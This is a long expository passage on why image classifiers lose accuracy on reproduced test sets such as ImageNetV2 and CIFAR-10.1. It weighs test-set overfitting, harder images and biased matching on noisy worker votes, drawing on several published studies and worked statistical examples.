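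Smaller test sets are still in use. By 2024 the organisers of ARC Prize, a contest in abstract visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. With 100 tasks and 10,000 entries, the classical bound allows errors of 25 percentage points even if no entry is adapted to earlier scores. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a survey of fifteen years of the platform, also presents wide gaps between public and private scores as illustrations of overfitting. However, it selects the competitions with the largest gaps, and the two it examines most closely, Optiver and M5 Forecasting, concern financial markets and retail sales. Public and private data in such contests can come from different periods, in which case the gap may have nothing to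 do with tuning.

The Kaggle results may not carry over fully to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Contestants have a reason not to tune too closely to the public score, because they know a hidden test set will decide the prize. Researchers who publish on a benchmark have no such reason, because the public score is the one they report. A competition also ends at a deadline, while work on the two benchmarks went on for years. In addition, all four researchers behind ImageNetV2 took part in the meta-analysis, though the data were Kaggle's. Still, tens of thousands of submissions in a single contest produced an effect of only about 1 point where the split was sound. Tuning on the benchmarks would have to be about ten times as harmful to account for the ImageNet drop.

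### Why reuse did so little harm

Blum and Hardt had a possible answer before anyone had reproduced the test sets. Their paper proposes the Ladder mechanism, a leaderboard that gives a contestant a new score only if her latest entry beats her previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of 1 point, there can be at most about 100 improvements between 0% and 100%, however many entries she makes. A short record of when each improvement came and what the score was therefore contains everything she learned from the leaderboard. Because there are few possible short records, the classical bound works again if it counts all the classifiers she might have submitted under any of them. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the best reported score grows at most with the cube root of log(kn)/n.

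They also tried their attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The attacker's public score was far better than chance under Kaggle's ordinary scoring, but it stayed within the range expected by chance under the Ladder, even after they adapted the attack to it.

No one imposed the Ladder on users of ImageNet, but Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts may follow it without knowing. A researcher who only asks whether her new model clearly beats the previous best gets no more information than the Ladder would give her. This is only partly plausible, because researchers also publish gains of a few tenths of a point and learn from models that failed, and both habits go beyond what the mechanism allows. Kaggle shows contestants every public score to about five decimal places. When Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 entries to a photo-quality competition under that system,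 they found public scores slightly worse than private ones, with the difference within normal variation. So something besides a coarse leaderboard must also limit overfitting.

Recht and colleagues add that researchers can overfit only with models they could produce. Unlike the attacker, who may submit any list of answers, a vision researcher changes a learning rate or adds a layer, trains the network on the same training images by much the same method, and discards it if it doesn't fit them well. This may yield so few substantially different models that their test scores remain accurate. Recht and colleagues had little evidence to choose between this explanation and the Ladder, beyond noticing that networks on CIFAR-10 shared many errors.

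In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues measured how similar 66 of the ImageNet models were by counting, for each of the 2,145 pairs, the original test images on which both models were right or both were wrong. The average pair agreed in this sense on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if the models made their mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%, so the choice of model made no difference on almost a third of the test set.

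A test set can be used to score more models reliably when the models are similar, because chance tends to raise or lower their scores together. If one model's score is close to its true accuracy, and a second model agrees with it on 85% of images, any additional chance error in the second model's score can come only from the remaining 15%. Mania and colleagues calculated how many fixed models could be scored on ImageNet's 50,000 images with every score within 1 point of the true accuracy, at 95% confidence. For models with an accuracy of 75.6%, an exact version of the classical bound allows 257,397 models, and accounting for the measured similarity allows about four times as many. On CIFAR-10, they ran an automatic search over network designs, which chooses new candidates based on earlier scores. Twenty randomly chosen designs from the search averaged 96.8% accuracy and agreed on 97.5% of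 images, compared with about 94% if their mistakes were independent. Accounting for this similarity increased the number of permissible models roughly tenfold.

These multipliers apply only to models fixed in advance, for which the classical bound was already adequate. When researchers adapt their models to earlier scores, the count must include every model they would have built after every possible sequence of scores, and Mania and colleagues note that this can easily reach 100 million. They can cover that many only by assuming that some images are easy for all models and that the models err independently on the rest. ImageNet models don't quite behave like that, although Mania and colleagues think the departure probably makes the true limit even higher. Their study gives a good reason why a decade of tuning might have done little damage, but it doesn't measure how much was done.

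If models from different years and laboratories misclassify the same pictures, a reproduced test set with somewhat more pictures of that kind will lower all their scores and leave their ranking almost unchanged, even if nobody tuned the models to the old test set.

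## The view that models fail on slightly harder images

Recht and colleagues think most of the accuracy drop comes from the images. They believe the people who searched for, judged and filtered pictures for the new test sets let in slightly harder ones than the original collectors had, and that classifiers are very sensitive to such a change. This effect is the distribution gap in the three-part equation for the accuracy drop. They mainly suspect the annotation step, where even the pay or the look of the task on the screen might change which pictures workers accept. Workers also have to decide what belongs in overlapping classes, such as ImageNet's "missile" and "projectile, missile".

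"Harder" here means harder for classifiers. In a small trial, people did about equally well on the most difficult old and new CIFAR-10 images. Recht and colleagues have strong evidence that small differences in how images are selected can change accuracy by ten points. It is more difficult to show that the old and new test sets differ in this way.

### Three test sets from one pool of photographs

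Recht and colleagues drew the two easier variants of ImageNetV2 from the same Flickr candidates as MatchedFrequency, the main version. For Threshold0.7 they sampled ten images per class from those that at least 70% of workers had selected. For TopImages they took the ten images in each class with the highest selection frequency. They reviewed these two sets by hand as well. The table gives the average change in accuracy across their models, compared with the original validation images.

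| Test set | Mean selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy (points) | Change in top-5 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original validation images | 0.71 | | |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

The three new sets share their source, search terms, upload dates, workers and reviewers, so the rule for selecting images must account for the differences between them. Changing that rule moves top-1 accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks in the collection, leaving out AlexNet and the SqueezeNets, small networks designed to match AlexNet. PNASNet Large, the best model on the original images, scores 72.2% on MatchedFrequency and 83.9% on TopImages. Someone who had built only one of these two sets could defend its figure as the model's accuracy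 on correctly labelled Flickr photographs.

Within MatchedFrequency, models scored about 20 points lower on the images that 40% to 60% of workers had selected than on the whole set. Recht and colleagues point out that one could build a test set from valid images, selected on average by more than half the workers, on which models would score even lower than on MatchedFrequency.

However, MatchedFrequency also poses a problem for this explanation. Its mean selection frequency is slightly higher than that of the original images, so if selection frequency captured everything that makes an image hard, models should have been about as accurate on the new images as on the originals, or slightly more accurate. Interpolation between the rows of the table suggests that the new images would need a mean selection frequency of about 0.90 for models to be as accurate on them as on the original images,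 whose mean is 0.71.

The same mismatch appears within a narrow band of selection frequencies. Models scored 10 to 15 points below their average for the whole validation set on original images that 40% to 60% of workers selected, and about 30 points below that average on new images in the same band. A new image therefore tended to be much harder than an original image with the same recorded frequency.

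The new pictures may differ in ways that affect classifiers but hardly affect workers' votes. Recht and colleagues mention small objects, photographic filters such as sepia, and unusual poses as possible differences, but they did not measure any of them. The recorded frequencies may also be inaccurate, and *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) attributes much of the drop to noise in measuring them. Whichever explanation is right, the three samples show how sensitive classifiers are to the way images are selected.

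### A single scale of difficulty

Harder images can also explain why the models' scores fall on a line. Recht and colleagues show this with a small mathematical model, which they offer as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty, τ, and each classifier has a skill, s. Within a test set, difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A classifier's chance of getting an image right depends only on the difference between skill and difficulty:

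P(right) = Φ(s − τ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x. When skill equals difficulty, the classifier has a 50% chance of classifying the image correctly. The chance is 84% when skill is one unit above difficulty and 16% when skill is one unit below.

The classifier's accuracy on the test set is the average of this chance over all the images. To find it, let Z be a random number from a standard normal distribution. Then Φ(s − τ) is the probability that Z is less than s − τ, which is the same as the probability that Z + τ is less than s. The sum of two independent normal quantities is also normal, and this one has mean μ and variance σ² + 1. Therefore

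accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

The probit scale undoes Φ. On that scale, the accuracy is simply a = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1). Now take two test sets, with μ₁ and σ₁ for the original and μ₂ and σ₂ for the reproduction. Solving the original set's equation for s and putting the result into the new set's equation gives

a(new) = u × a(original) + v

u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)

v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

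Neither u nor v depends on the skill s, so all classifiers lie on one line. Raising the mean difficulty moves the line down, and changing the spread of difficulty tilts it.

Suppose both variances are 1 and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5. Then u is 1 and v is −0.5 / √2, or about −0.354. Each classifier loses 0.354 units on the probit scale:

| Original accuracy | On the probit scale | After the shift | New accuracy | Accuracy drop (points) |
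|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.93 | 82% | 8 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.49 | 69% | 11 |
| 60% | 0.25 | −0.10 | 46% | 14 |

The strongest classifier loses the fewest points because it has the fewest borderline answers, not because it is robust in some special way. The accuracy gap between the best and worst classifiers grows from 30 percentage points on the original test set to 36 on the reproduction, so a line through these scores would have a slope of about 1.2. The difficulty model therefore produces both a stable ranking and a slope above 1 without further assumptions.

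This invented shift happens to be close to the real one for ImageNet. Subtracting 0.354 from the original probit accuracies predicts 72.5% for PNASNet Large, which scored 72.2% on the new images, and 66.6% for ResNet-152, which scored 67.0%. For AlexNet the prediction is 42.5%, against a measured 44.0%. The same subtraction is therefore accurate to within 1.5 points for networks whose original scores are up to 26 points apart. It is less accurate for the weakest Fisher vector model, predicting 12.4% against a measured 15.0%, though slightly changing the slope of the line would remove some of that error.

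On CIFAR-10, the loss of about 0.45 probit units corresponds to a rise of about 0.6 in mean difficulty if the variance is again 1. By this measure, CIFAR-10.1 differs more from its original than ImageNetV2 does. This weakens the argument against tuning that rests on the smaller accuracy drop on CIFAR-10, because the CIFAR-10 models lost slightly more than the ImageNet models on the probit scale. But comparing probit units across benchmarks is risky because the spread of difficulty may differ between them.

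For top-5 accuracy on TopImages, the slope of the line in plain percentages is only 0.88. Recht and colleagues could not tell whether this was a sign of tuning or an effect of scores close to 100%, and the probit scale also helps with this question. PNASNet Large rose from 96.2% to 97.2% and AlexNet from 79.1% to 81.8%. On the probit scale these are gains of about 0.14 and 0.10 units, so the better model gained at least as much as the weaker one. The effect of scores close to 100% is therefore enough to explain the low slope.

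Top-1 scores on TopImages fit this view less well. Every convolutional network gained between 1.0 and 3.5 points on these images, but none of the three Fisher vector models gained, and one fell from 35.1% to 34.2%. Perhaps the images that people find easy are easy for convolutional networks but not for Fisher vector models, in which case a single scale of difficulty is too simple. But the difficulty model can also account for this result if TopImages has a narrower spread of difficulty as well as a lower mean, because the line then becomes steeper and the weakest models benefit least. The losses are also small enough to be due to chance.

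That flexibility is the difficulty model's main weakness. No one measures τ independently, so researchers choose u and v after seeing the scores, and the model could fit many pairs of test sets. The normal distribution is used for convenience, and Recht and colleagues note that other S-shaped curves would also give a linear relationship. The difficulty model also doesn't identify what in a photograph makes it hard.

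### Harder or different in kind

Ranking images on a single scale of difficulty assumes that the new test set simply has more hard images of the same kinds as the old one. The new images might instead contain things that were rare or absent in the old ones, such as other viewpoints or backgrounds. In that case, training on similar images might recover much of the lost accuracy, and a classifier that happened to learn the right features could do well where others failed.

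Recht and colleagues looked for such a difference in CIFAR-10.1. They added half of its images, about 1,000, to the 50,000 training images, retrained a VGG network and tested it on the other half. Two runs with different random halves gave accuracies of 85.1% and 85.4%, compared with 84.9% without the extra images. If CIFAR-10.1 contained a kind of picture missing from the original training data, the added examples should have helped more. But they made up only 2% of the training data, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

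They also trained networks to tell the two test sets apart, using 1,600 images from each, and tested them on 400 more from each. The best network was right 53.1% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 49.6% to 56.6%, so it may have done no better than chance. This is evidence against an obvious difference in colour, sharpness or framing, but much weaker evidence against a difference in difficulty. Someone who knew exactly which images VGG misclassifies, and labelled those "new" and all the others "old", would be right about 93.0% of the old images and 15.1% of the new ones, or 54% overall. An 8-point drop in accuracy is therefore compatible with two sets of images that are almost impossible to tell apart.

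Other annotators built a second reproduction, CIFAR-10.2, for the 2020 workshop paper *Harder or Different?* (Lu, Nott and colleagues). Accuracy fell again. In *Deephys* (Sarkar, Groth and colleagues, 2023), a study of how networks respond to unfamiliar data, a network did about 10% worse on CIFAR-10.2 than on the original test set. This second drop makes it less likely that the first came only from the personal taste of the two people who selected the CIFAR-10.1 images, since new annotators would have had no particular reason to reproduce it. The two reproductions are not fully independent, however, because Ludwig Schmidt worked on both.

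The scores on CIFAR-10.2 also fall on a line, as the difficulty model predicts. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.2 in *Accuracy on the Line* and fitted a line on the probit scale. Its R², the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for, was 0.997. The R² for CIFAR-10.1, with the same number of models, was 0.995.

Sarkar and colleagues tested whether CIFAR-10.2 differs in kind from CIFAR-10 by inserting a layer of 50 artificial neurons, few enough for a person to inspect, just before the output of an 18-layer ResNet. For each neuron, they compared the images that activated it most strongly in each set and calculated how its average response varied by class. The neurons responded to nearly the same features and classes in both sets. For example, a neuron that fired for dogs in CIFAR-10 also did so in CIFAR-10.2.

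This is weak evidence that the new images are harder rather than different. If a small minority of a class's images were unusual, the average over the class would hardly change, but accuracy could still fall by several points.

Sarkar and colleagues explained the drop differently. Among pictures that the network had confused between "plane" and "dog", they found more mislabelled and difficult images in CIFAR-10.2 than in the original. If wrong labels caused most of the loss, the classifiers would not be at fault. But they gave examples rather than a count, and one would expect wrong labels to be concentrated among confused images in any test set.

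Wrong labels would also produce a different pattern of scores. Suppose that 10% of the new images had wrong labels and the rest were as hard as before. A classifier would fail on nearly all the mislabelled images, so it would lose about a tenth of its accuracy. A model at 98% would fall to about 88% and one at 80% to 72%. The stronger model would lose more points, whereas on CIFAR-10.1 the stronger models lost fewer. No model could score much above 90%, so the points would bend away from a straight line on the probit scale as the original scores approached 100%. The close fit that Miller and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.2 is hard to reconcile with wrong labels as the main cause, though a few per cent of the labels could still be wrong without changing the line much.

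### Why the scores fall on a line

A straight line does not require normally distributed difficulty. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, derive an approximate line from weaker assumptions. They assume that the classifiers mostly succeed on the same images and that the new test set does not differ too much from the old one, in a sense they define.

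Suppose three classifiers score 60%, 70% and 80% on the original test set, and each better one gets right every image that the weaker ones do. Then all three are right on 60% of the images, only the better two on another 10%, only the best on another 10%, and none on the remaining 20%. Now suppose that on a harder test set all three are right on 45% of the images, and each of the 10% groups grows to 12%. The scores become 45%, 57% and 69%, which lie on a straight line when plotted against the original scores. If the two groups instead grow unequally, to 14% and 10%, the middle classifier scores 59%, which is 2 points above that line.

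How far the middle classifier can stray therefore depends on how unevenly the slices change. If a slice can shrink by at most a fraction δ₁ or grow by at most a fraction δ₂, and the accuracy gaps between neighbouring classifiers are a and b, Mania and Sra prove that

distance from the line ≤ (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 × 2ab/(a + b) + small terms

The small terms allow for slices that are tiny or empty in the original set. To find realistic values, Mania and Sra measured six slices for every trio of 66 of the ImageNet models, 274,560 slices in all. No slice shrank by more than 31% or grew by more than 38% from the original images to ImageNetV2, apart from an allowance of less than 1 percentage point. These values give a maximum distance of about 5.5 points for classifiers at 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy.

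Real classifiers are not perfectly ordered, so Mania and Sra also measured the share of images that the weaker of two models gets right and the stronger one gets wrong. For two models with accuracies of 70% and 80% and independent mistakes, the share would be 14%. Among the ImageNet models, it was less than 9% for every pair and less than 5% for about three quarters of the pairs. Allowing a share of 5% raises the maximum distance in the example from 5.5 points to 8.4. Without any such ordering, the guarantee fails. Mania and Sra construct three classifiers with independent mistakes, and a shift no larger than the one measured for ImageNetV2 puts one of them 16 points off the line.

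The theory explains why scores should lie roughly on a line, but the real scores lie much closer to one than it guarantees. On the probit scale, every ImageNet model was within about 1 point of the fitted line. This close fit doesn't show that the difficulty model is correct, because Mania and Sra found that two line segments fitted to the untransformed percentages did almost as well, with an R² of 0.997 against 0.998 for the probit line.

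The theory's guarantee is weak for CIFAR-10.1 because some slices that made up at most 3% of the original images more than doubled in size. Such small slices are common on a benchmark where most models score above 90%. The scores still lie close to a line, so the theory's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for one.

The theory also doesn't determine how large the drop is. Its calculation leaves out images that all three classifiers get right and images that all three get wrong. Replacing some of the first kind with the second lowers every score by the same amount and keeps the line straight. The line could therefore be straight whether the drop was 2 points or 20.

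Miller and colleagues showed that the lines hold for many kinds of models and training. They trained more than 3,000 models, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by comparing it with stored training images, and random forests, which combine many decision trees. They varied the settings, tested networks after each pass through the training data, and trained some models on as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. These changes moved models only along the line for CIFAR-10.2. Recht and colleagues had already found that a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand tiny malicious changes to pixels lay almost exactly on their line for CIFAR-10.1.

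The lines also appear when the new images clearly differ in kind from the old ones. Miller and colleagues found one when they added artificial fog to the CIFAR-10 test images, and another for CINIC-10, a benchmark that uses the CIFAR-10 classes but takes pictures from ImageNet. So a line for a reproduced test set doesn't show that its images are merely harder examples of the old kind.

Under some shifts, models' scores do not fall on a line. When Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue from several hospitals and tested them on tissue from another hospital, models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Adding random pixel noise to CIFAR-10 images also scattered the scores. At least one of Mania and Sra's two conditions must fail in such cases. Reproduced test sets have shown no such scatter, which suggests that whatever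 changed in them affects nearly all classifiers in much the same way.

Mania and Sra could not explain why classifiers succeed and fail on the same images. The results of Miller and colleagues point to the training data, since methods as different as nearest neighbours and deep networks fall on the same line when trained on the same images. But training on other data doesn't always move a model off the line, because networks pretrained on ImageNet still fell on the CIFAR-10 lines.

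## The view that the matching step made ImageNetV2 harder

Judging by the votes of Mechanical Turk workers, the images in ImageNetV2 should have been slightly easier than the original validation images, yet models scored about 12 points lower on them. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and four colleagues argue that these votes were misleading. Recht and colleagues used the votes to choose the new images, but each image had only about ten. By chance, some pictures that relatively few people would recognise got too many votes and entered the test set as if they were clearer than they are. On this view, most of the accuracy drop comes from the matching step, which was meant to make the two test sets comparable.

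Researchers in other fields often match samples. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of repeating a drug trial for an age-linked disease, where the new patients must have the same mix of ages as the old ones for the results to be comparable. Doctors know their patients' ages, but nobody knows an image's true selection frequency, which is the share of all possible workers who would mark it. The builders had only the share among the ten or so workers who saw it.

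### Two piles of coins

Engstrom and colleagues use two piles of coins to explain the problem. The coins in pile A always land heads, and those in pile B are fair. A researcher wants to pick coins from pile B that behave like the coins in pile A, so she flips every coin ten times. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads all ten times. If pile B holds 10,240 coins, about ten will land heads every time, and she takes those as her matched sample.

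Her ten coins have the same record so far as the coins in pile A. But if she flips them ten more times, they will land heads about half the time. She needs new flips to discover this, however carefully she studies the first ten, because she used those to choose the coins.

Photographs differ less starkly than these coins, but the same thing happens to them. Suppose seven out of ten workers mark a picture as a whippet. The true share might be 0.6 with some luck, or 0.8 with some bad luck. Which is more likely depends on where the picture came from, as Bayes' rule makes explicit:

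p(true frequency | votes) ∝ p(votes | true frequency) × p(true frequency)

The first factor on the right is the same for every picture, but the second depends on the collection the picture came from. The original validation images had already passed ImageNet's filter, while the candidates for ImageNetV2 came straight from a Flickr search. A score of seven votes out of ten is therefore more likely to be too high for a Flickr candidate than for an original image. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, when new workers give a low selection frequency to an image that has already passed ImageNet's filter, that frequency is more likely to be an underestimate than a sign of a poor image.

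This would also help explain why new images with middling selection frequencies were so much harder for models than original images with the same recorded frequencies. The new images probably had lower true frequencies.

### How far ten votes distort the match

Engstrom and colleagues work out the size of the bias in a simplified case. They assume that true selection frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β). For ImageNet they replace α with α + 1, which shifts the distribution towards higher frequencies. With α = β = 2, the mean is 0.5 for the Flickr pool and 0.6 for ImageNet.

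The builder sees k votes out of n for each candidate and accepts it with a probability proportional to

(share of ImageNet images with k votes) / (share of Flickr images with k votes)

If the votes were exact, this rule would reproduce the ImageNet distribution. For these two curves, the ratio is proportional to k + α. A candidate with true frequency s gets n × s votes on average, so its chance of acceptance is proportional to n × s + α.

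The two terms in that sum do different things. The term n × s favours images in proportion to their true frequency, and this is exactly what it takes to turn the Flickr curve into the ImageNet curve. The term α is the same for every image, however few people would recognise it, so it lets in an unfiltered sample of the Flickr pool. Scaled so that the shares add up to 1, the true frequencies in the new test set follow

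n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr distribution

The table shows the result for α = β = 2.

| Workers per image | Weight of ImageNet distribution | Weight of Flickr distribution | Mean true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.571 |
| 40 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.591 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0.600 |

With ten workers per image, more than a quarter of the new set in effect comes from the raw Flickr search results. The builder would not notice, because the votes she used for matching would still average exactly 0.600. Adding workers reduces that share slowly. Getting it down to 1% would take 396 workers per image, or more than 80 million votes for the 208,145 candidates in the real project.

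These figures illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate the real bias. Engstrom and colleagues chose the two curves to keep the algebra simple. The real bias depends on how much the Flickr pool differed from ImageNet, and if the two had been alike, noisy votes would have caused none.

The matching step may also have been flawed because Recht and colleagues sorted images into only five bins. Within a bin, the original images could have clustered near the top and the Flickr images near the bottom. Engstrom and colleagues think this mattered little on average because the recorded means of the two sets were almost equal.

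### Asking new workers

The coin example suggests testing this view with new votes that played no part in choosing the images. Engstrom and colleagues reused the first team's task with some changes. They had 40 workers judge each of the 10,000 ImageNetV2 images and a sample of original validation images. Each grid of 48 pictures held ten original images, ten from ImageNetV2, 22 other Flickr images and six controls that mostly did not belong to the class. Each worker saw the pictures in a different random order, with no indication of which set a picture came from.

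The original images had a mean selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, each with a margin of 0.1 points. Both means are higher than the first team's, probably because the second team screened its workers. More importantly, the new images scored 4.5 points lower than the originals, whereas the first team had found them 2 points higher. Discarding the answers of unreliable workers, which removed about a tenth of all votes, widened the gap to 4.6 points.

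The new experiment used other workers, better pay and different grids. It is hard to see why these changes would have favoured the original images and so produced the deficit, since workers judged both kinds side by side. Still, Engstrom and colleagues also looked for the bias in the first team's own votes, where none of these differences exist.

They began by repeating the matching with fewer votes per image. With no matching at all, models scored almost 21 points lower on the Flickr images than on the original test set. Matching with five votes reduced the drop to 14 points, and matching with ten reduced it to about 12. If ten votes had been enough, the drop should have levelled off by that point, but it was still shrinking.

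They then split the votes on each candidate into two groups, using five votes to choose images and setting the rest aside. The resulting test set had a mean selection frequency of 0.71 on the votes used for choosing, the same as the original images, but only 0.69 on the votes set aside.

In the last check, they changed the pool instead of the number of votes. They removed every candidate that fewer than two of four set-aside workers had marked, then matched the remaining images to ImageNet using five other votes. The resulting test set had a recorded mean frequency within 0.2 points of one drawn from the full pool, but accuracy was about 3 points higher on it than the 62% on the other. This is the strongest evidence of the three checks, because matching that worked as intended would have cancelled out the difference between the pools and made accuracy the same on both test sets.

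The gap on the first team's set-aside votes was only 2 points, while the new workers found a gap of 4.5 points. The first team's gap should have been larger, because matching on five votes should produce more bias than matching on ten. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the difference between two means is a poor guide to the effect on accuracy. If half the workers had ignored the task and marked nothing, the gap between the means would have halved, but the two sets would have differed just as much in difficulty. The first team did not screen its workers, so some of them may well have been careless. Even so, Engstrom and colleagues concede that the old data has too few votes per image for a reliable estimate of the correction.

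### Turning frequencies into accuracy

A lower selection frequency matters here only if it lowers accuracy. To measure this effect, Engstrom and colleagues ask how a model would score on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same mix of true selection frequencies as the original test set. They call the answer the selection-adjusted accuracy and use it to split the accuracy drop:

accuracy drop = (original accuracy − adjusted accuracy) + (adjusted accuracy − ImageNetV2 accuracy)

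The second bracket is the part that comes from the difference in selection frequency. The first is the remainder, which can include tuning and any other difference between the two sets. They leave out sampling error in the new images, which they consider negligible.

To see how the adjustment works, suppose half the new images have a frequency of 0.6 and a model gets 50% of them right, while the other half have a frequency of 0.9 and it gets 80% right. Its accuracy on the new images is 65%. If only a fifth of the original images have a frequency of 0.6 and the rest have 0.9, the adjusted accuracy is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 80, or 74%. If the model scores 76% on the original test set, the different mix of frequencies would account for 9 of the 11 lost points, and 2 would remain unexplained.

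The true frequencies are unknown for real images. Engstrom and colleagues tried three ways to work around this, using more than a hundred pretrained models whose accuracy on the original test set ranged from 63% to 85%. The table gives the average drop in accuracy that remained after each adjustment.

| Adjustment | Remaining accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 |
| Reweighting on 5 votes per image | 8.5 |
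| Reweighting on 10 votes | 7.3 |
| Reweighting on 40 votes | 5.7 |
| Reweighting with jackknife correction | 4.6 |
| Parametric model | 3.6 |

Simple reweighting treats the recorded votes as the true frequencies. The researchers group the new images by the number of workers who marked them, calculate a model's accuracy in each group, and average these accuracies, weighting each group by its share of the original test set. Each group needs enough images to give a stable accuracy, which seems a safe assumption with 10,000 images and 41 possible vote counts. Halving the number of images hardly changed the result.

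But reweighting also matches on noisy votes, so it has the same bias. Some unclear pictures land in the groups with many votes and lower the accuracy there, while some clear ones land in the groups with few votes and raise it. The groups therefore differ less in accuracy than they should, and the adjustment is too small. The table shows this effect, since the remaining drop shrinks each time the number of votes rises.

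The jackknife, a standard statistical tool from the 1940s and 1950s, estimates how far this trend would continue with unlimited votes. One leaves out each vote in turn, repeats the calculation with n − 1 votes, and compares the average of these results with the result from all n:

estimated bias = (n − 1) × (average result with one vote left out − result with all votes)

To see why this works, suppose the bias is exactly c/n for some constant c. Leaving out one vote raises it to c/(n − 1), an increase of c/(n(n − 1)). Multiplying that increase by n − 1 gives c/n, and subtracting this estimate from the original result removes the bias.

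The method therefore assumes that the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. As a rough check, the table shows that the drop fell by 1.2 points between 5 and 10 votes. If the bias followed 1/n exactly, the drop would have been 6.4 points at 40 votes, but it was 5.7, so the bias shrinks somewhat more slowly than the jackknife assumes. Engstrom and colleagues noticed the same departure in their own plots and concluded that the jackknife probably corrects too little.

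Their third approach models the true frequencies directly. For each test set, they assume that the true frequencies follow a blend of three beta distributions and that each worker independently votes for an image with probability equal to its true frequency. They then find the blend that makes the recorded votes most probable. Next, they fit a smooth curve for a model's accuracy at each true frequency, choosing the curve that best reproduces the recorded results after accounting for noise in the votes. They combine this curve with the true frequencies estimated for the original images to get the adjusted accuracy.

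The correction reduces the drop from 11.7 points (±1.0) to 3.6 points (±1.5). By this estimate, the difference in selection frequency accounts for 8.1 points, or about 70% of the original drop. The result changed little with fewer than half of the workers or with more than four times as many parameters.

The correction also lowers the slope of the line relating old and new accuracy, from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09 for these models. After the correction, weaker and stronger models lose about the same number of percentage points.

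### How much of the correction to accept

A correction of 8.1 points looks large compared with a difference of 4.5 points in mean selection frequency. If accuracy rose evenly from 0% for pictures that nobody marks to 100% for pictures that everybody marks, a 4.5-point drop in frequency would lower accuracy by 4.5 points. The correction could reach 8.1 points only if accuracy rose much more steeply over the part of the scale where the two sets differ.

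It is fairly safe to say that about half of the ImageNet drop goes with lower selection frequency, because simple reweighting on 40 votes accounts for 6.0 points without any assumptions about the shape of the curves. A reasonable best estimate is 70%, but it is less secure because the other 2.1 points depend more on the modelling. The fitted curves place many more images near the top of the scale than the raw votes do, and 40 votes don't separate those images well. A picture that 95% of workers would mark still has about a 13% chance of getting all 40 votes.

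Engstrom and colleagues name two other sources of bias they did not model, both of which could reduce the remaining 3.6 points. One is that some workers mark almost every picture and others mark very few, regardless of what the pictures show. The coin-flip assumption treats all workers alike, so the model underestimates the noise in the votes, and the true correction may be larger.

The other source is a change in workers' standards. Workers accepted the original images around 2010, and workers in 2018 accepted them again when the first team matched its new images to them. The new images passed only the 2018 check. If the two groups used somewhat different criteria, the original images met both sets and should be clearer on average. The museum models among the new "great white shark" pictures may be an example, since the 2018 workers accepted many of them although they were rarer among the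 original images. Without more information about the first experiment, nobody can say how large this effect is.

The adjustment could also overstate the effect of matching, because it measures how much accuracy goes with a difference in selection frequency, whatever caused that difference. If Flickr users had begun to upload pictures with smaller objects, for instance, both votes and accuracy might have fallen, and the adjustment would include that loss. The checks on the first team's votes show that noisy matching lowered the selection frequency of the new images, but not that it caused the whole 4.5-point difference.

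Selection frequency is also an imperfect measure of how hard an image is for a model. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* found that a 50-layer ResNet generally did better on ImageNet classes with higher selection frequencies, but there were exceptions. Two sets of images with identical selection frequencies could still differ in difficulty, and such differences may account for some of the remaining 3.6 points.

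Noisy votes cannot explain the drop on CIFAR-10.1, because its builders judged the pictures themselves and matched them on search keywords, which they knew exactly. A reproduced test set can therefore be several points harder without any matching bias, and whatever caused this on CIFAR-10 probably has a counterpart on ImageNet.

### Consequences for the other explanations

With the corrected slope, better models no longer gain more on the new images than on the old ones, which removes one argument against tuning as an explanation. The slope still counts against heavy tuning, because its margin of error runs from 0.92 to 1.10. At 0.92, though, 8% of the progress on the original test set could be luck, or almost 2 of the 22 points that separate the weakest and strongest of these models.

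Tuning that inflated every model's score equally could also account for part of the remaining 3.6 points. Engstrom and colleagues say they can't separate tuning from other differences between the two sets. But their correction reduces the most that tuning could explain from almost 12 points to 3.6.

The correction mostly helps the view that models fail on slightly harder images, because the new votes no longer contradict it. Engstrom and colleagues think their result supports the first team's finding that models are sensitive to selection frequency. The average model loses about 8 points of accuracy when 81% of workers recognise the test images instead of 85%, which hardly suggests that models are robust.

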